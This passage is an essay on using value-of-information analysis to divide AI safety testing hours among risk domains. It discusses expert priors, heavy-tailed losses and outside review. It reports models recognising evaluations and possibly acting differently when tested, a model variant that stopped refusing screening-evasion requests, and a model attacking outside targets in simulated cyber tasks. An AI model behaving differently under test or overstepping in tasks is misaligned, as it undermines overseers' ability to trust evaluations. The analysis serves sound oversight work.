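A laboratory that assigned its hours one at a time, always to the domain where the next hour adds most, would miss the better split even with the correct mean of −20. The first hour on biology would still be worth almost nothing, so the experts would never start on it. To find the better split, the laboratory has to compare whole blocks of hours.

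As the mean rises from −80, the best allocation for biology stays at zero until the mean reaches about −37, then jumps to around 240 hours. The experts therefore only have to judge whether light safeguards would probably cost more or less than $37 million, without agreeing on a precise figure.

The result also depends on the spread, s. If the experts were overconfident and s should be 60, the 2.3% chance rises to 9%. Each expert hour is as noisy as before but the prior is weaker, so n₀ falls to 178. A 200/310/90 split is then worth $5.89 million, slightly more than a split that leaves biology out. If s should be 80, n₀ falls to 100 and a 300/230/70 split is worth $9.15 million.

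### Getting the numbers from experts

For new risks there may be no data from which to estimate m, s and n₀. Fenwick and colleagues recommend asking experts for probability distributions when evidence is thin. An input about which little is known needs a wide distribution. They warn against leaving it out for that reason, because doing so amounts to treating it as certain.

The laboratory can get m and s by asking the experts for a best estimate and a 95% interval. For biology, the interval from −158 to −2 is 156 wide, and dividing by 3.92 gives an s of about 40. To get n₀, the laboratory can ask how far the experts would move their estimate after an imaginary result, such as 200 hours of cyberattack tests that pointed to −15 when their estimate was 5. A move to −5, halfway, implies an n₀ of 200, while a move to zero, a quarter of the way, implies 600.

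Jackson and colleagues give a similar conversion for a probability. An estimate p with a standard error σ is worth about p(1 − p)/σ² − 1 observations. For an estimate of 20%, a standard error of ten percentage points corresponds to 15 observations, and a standard error of one point corresponds to 1,599. An expert who claims the smaller error can judge whether their experience amounts to about 1,600 cases.

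Experts may have no sound basis for any of these numbers, and a formula can make their guesses look like measurements. This is a serious objection to quoting $5.84 million as a forecast. It is a less serious objection to the ranking of splits if the laboratory repeats the calculation over the range of answers its experts gave. In this example, cyberattack deserves a few hundred hours under every prior tried so far, while the case for biology depends on whether its mean is above or below −37. The laboratory learns where to put more effort into elicitation, although it still has to make a judgement there.

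### A minimum for every domain

Reserving 60 hours for biology and splitting the other 540 between the remaining two domains as 440 and 100 gives a total of $5.72 million under the original prior, about $120,000 (2%) less than the best allocation. As a test of whether light safeguards are better, those 60 hours are worth four cents. Even with a prior mean of −20, they would be worth only $550,000, compared with $3.35 million for 300 hours, so the reserve gives poor protection against a wrong prior.

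The case for it depends on being able to repair strong safeguards that turn out not to work, an option the example leaves out.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example of this. Between 26 October and 13 November, SecureBio assessed the biological risks of an OpenAI model and found no distinct jump in capabilities over earlier models. But an early variant, tested with the separate filters for biological requests switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the benchmark. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have made up for the early variant's failure to refuse. Still, a short test led to a repair in a domain where a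 calculation based only on capability might have assigned no hours.

The reserve pays for itself if it has about a 1% chance of finding a problem worth $12 million. Nobody can estimate that chance well, but a laboratory can compare the 1% figure with its own record of surprises.

The same reasoning applies to hazards nobody has listed. A formula that divides hours among biology, cyberattack and fraud assigns none to a fourth danger. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledged a related limit in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the tests covered a narrow range of undesired behaviours and could miss others. A laboratory could use part of its reserve for open-ended search, in which experts look for any serious failure instead of measuring a chosen one. In return for the 2% loss,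 it would get some protection against an incomplete list, though the calculation can't show whether 60 hours is enough.

### Tests that models recognise

The example so far assumes that enough testing would reveal each option's true advantage. This assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because repeating the test reproduces the same error.

By 2026 this was a common finding. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6%. OpenAI reports Apollo's view that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, especially after only three days of testing.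 Anthropic found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models. In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, according to its system card, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

When a model recognises a test, the result may be too favourable or too unfavourable, by an unknown amount. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic on an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some misaligned behaviour then rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, so the ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it is. But a model that believes it is in a simulation may also act more recklessly than in real use. UK AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack outside targets in simulated cybersecurity tasks, and could not tell how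 much the model's doubts about the simulation had influenced this behaviour.

Suppose each cyberattack test has a lasting bias, equally likely to favour light or strong safeguards, with a standard deviation τ. The spread of revised estimates becomes

s′ = s² / √(s² + τ² + s²n₀/n)

More hours shrink the last term under the square root but do not change τ². If τ is 20, so the laboratory is 90% sure the bias is less than $33 million in either direction, then 490 hours on cyberattack are worth $3.02 million instead of $4.52 million. Hours on this test can never be worth more than a total of $3.49 million, the value of 200 unbiased hours. A laboratory that ignored the bias would expect $4.52 million and get about $2.96 million.

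The best split becomes roughly 0/435/165, but moving these hours to fraud adds only about $20,000 to the value of 0/490/110. The laboratory gains much more by making the tests more realistic. Halving τ to 10 raises the value of 490 hours to $4.01 million, and 173 hours of these better tests are worth as much as 490 hours of the original ones. The laboratory could therefore spend up to 317 hours on realism without losing value.

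It could also use two very different kinds of test. If their biases are independent, spending 245 hours on each is worth $3.62 million, more than unlimited time on either one alone. The advantage disappears if the model recognises both in the same way.

Jackson and colleagues found this pattern in a model of air pollution and strokes. They compared regional data, which might be biased for a single area, with data from the area itself. As the possible bias grew, the regional data became less valuable relative to the uncertainty, and the local data more valuable. For a laboratory, evidence from real use is the closest thing to local data.

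OpenAI tried to approximate this by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A program simulated the tools, and a monitor flagged misaligned actions. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for the older model. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. This check can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, and Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this. A laboratory should therefore keep some allowance for the bias in its calculation, even after a reassuring result.

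### Rare and enormous losses

A normal prior treats losses of many times the standard deviation as practically impossible. Severe AI risks may not be like that. Suppose light cyberattack safeguards have a 1% chance of leading to a $1 billion loss, and otherwise the original prior applies. Their expected advantage falls from $5 million to −$5.05 million:

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05

Without any test results, the laboratory should now choose strong safeguards. If 490 hours of ordinary testing reveal nothing about the rare loss, they are still worth $4.43 million, nearly the same as before. That value now comes from the chance that the results justify relaxing the safeguards. Learning only whether the billion-dollar loss is possible would be worth $4.95 million. A laboratory that relied on the normal formula would spend all 490 hours on ordinary tests and might never look for the failure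 that determines which safeguards it should choose.

The preferred safeguard changes when the chance of the loss passes about 0.5%. Experts can hardly distinguish 0.4% from 0.6% for an event that has never happened. The size of the loss is just as uncertain, and if it is $2 billion, the preferred safeguard changes at about 0.25% instead. If the assumed losses have no upper limit, the expected value may depend almost entirely on the worst case someone chose to include.

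Heavier tails still do not justify much testing for biology. Using a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, with the same mean of −80 and standard deviation of 40, makes extreme values far more likely and raises the EVPI from $0.34 million to $0.93 million. The EVPI remains small because most of the extra risk is of losses from light safeguards, which the laboratory already avoids.

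The best way to handle heavy tails is to treat the disaster separately, with its own probability and tests, and to try several values for both the probability and the loss. If the preferred safeguard changes within a plausible range of those values, the calculation cannot determine which safeguard to choose. The laboratory can then fall back on a capability threshold it set beforehand.

### Findings that apply to several domains

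The example also treats the three domains as separate, although one finding may apply to several. A way of disguising requests that defeats the cyberattack safeguards may also defeat the fraud safeguards. Jackson and colleagues draw a similar distinction in public health, where learning how strongly pollution raises the risk of disease improves the estimates for every area, but measuring pollution in one area improves only that area's estimate.

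Suppose an hour on cyberattack provides as much information about fraud as half an hour on fraud itself. The 0/490/110 split is then worth $6.01 million, but putting all 600 hours into cyberattack is worth $6.17 million because the overlap provides the equivalent of 300 hours on fraud. The laboratory learns more about fraud than before without spending any hours on it directly.

Shared information can also reduce the value of further tests. Fenwick and colleagues note that the value of learning several inputs together usually doesn't equal the sum of the values of learning each one separately. If two teams each count the same discovery in full, the laboratory will overestimate the return on its budget.

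Results from one domain are a better guide to another when the two are similar. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with invented pollution data from six areas, which they use to predict the health gains in a seventh. When the six areas differed widely, the standard deviation of the prediction was 669 stroke cases, and perfect local information about transport's share of pollution would have cut it to 244. When the areas were similar, the standard deviation was 247, and the same information would have cut it to 103. An AI laboratory that adds a domain can rely more on its earlier results if its safeguards have failed at similar rates in every domain so far, but it needs new tests if those rates have varied widely.

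A laboratory may not have the data to estimate these connections. As a simpler adjustment, the laboratory can separate general tests, such as attempts to disguise a request, from tests that depend on specialist knowledge. It can then give the general tests their own budget line and count their benefit once across all the domains. Work on making tests harder to recognise also belongs in that line, since the same bias may affect all the tests.

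### Who chooses the prior

A developer that wants to release a model with light safeguards has an incentive to choose inputs that favour them. In the cyberattack example, changing the mean from 5 to 45 makes light safeguards look almost certainly right. It also cuts the EVPI from $5.73 million to about $85,000, so the tests that might expose the mistake no longer seem worth their cost. Understating the standard deviation can have the same effect.

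An outside review of the inputs is the best safeguard against this. It can help even if the reviewers are wrong, because their disagreement with the developer is a reason to test. Suppose the developer's mean is 45 and the reviewers' is −15, both with a standard deviation of 20. The developer's EVPI is $0.08 million and the reviewers' is $2.62 million. Somebody who gives the two views equal weight should value perfect information at $8.85 million, more than either side does, because the sides disagree about which safeguards to use.

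Developers sometimes raise their risk estimates even when doing so is inconvenient. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", having become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A prior should respond to surprises this way, but Anthropic revised its estimate only after the incidents had occurred.

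Reviewers may also have their own interests, such as a contract that depends on finding more to test, and they may know less about the model than its developers. The laboratory can limit both problems by recording each side's inputs and reasons before testing begins, and by publishing the values at which the allocation would change. An outsider who cannot judge whether −80 is the right figure for biology may still be able to judge whether −37 is plausible.

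The laboratory can also ask for stronger evidence when a convenient prior would do more damage if wrong. A mistaken estimate of −80 in biology leaves strong safeguards in place and mainly makes the model less useful than it could be, whereas a mistaken estimate of 45 in cyberattack removes both the safeguards and the tests. A sensible rule would let a domain fall to its minimum hours on the developer's estimate alone if strong safeguards remain, but require the outside reviewers' agreement if the developer plans to use light ones.
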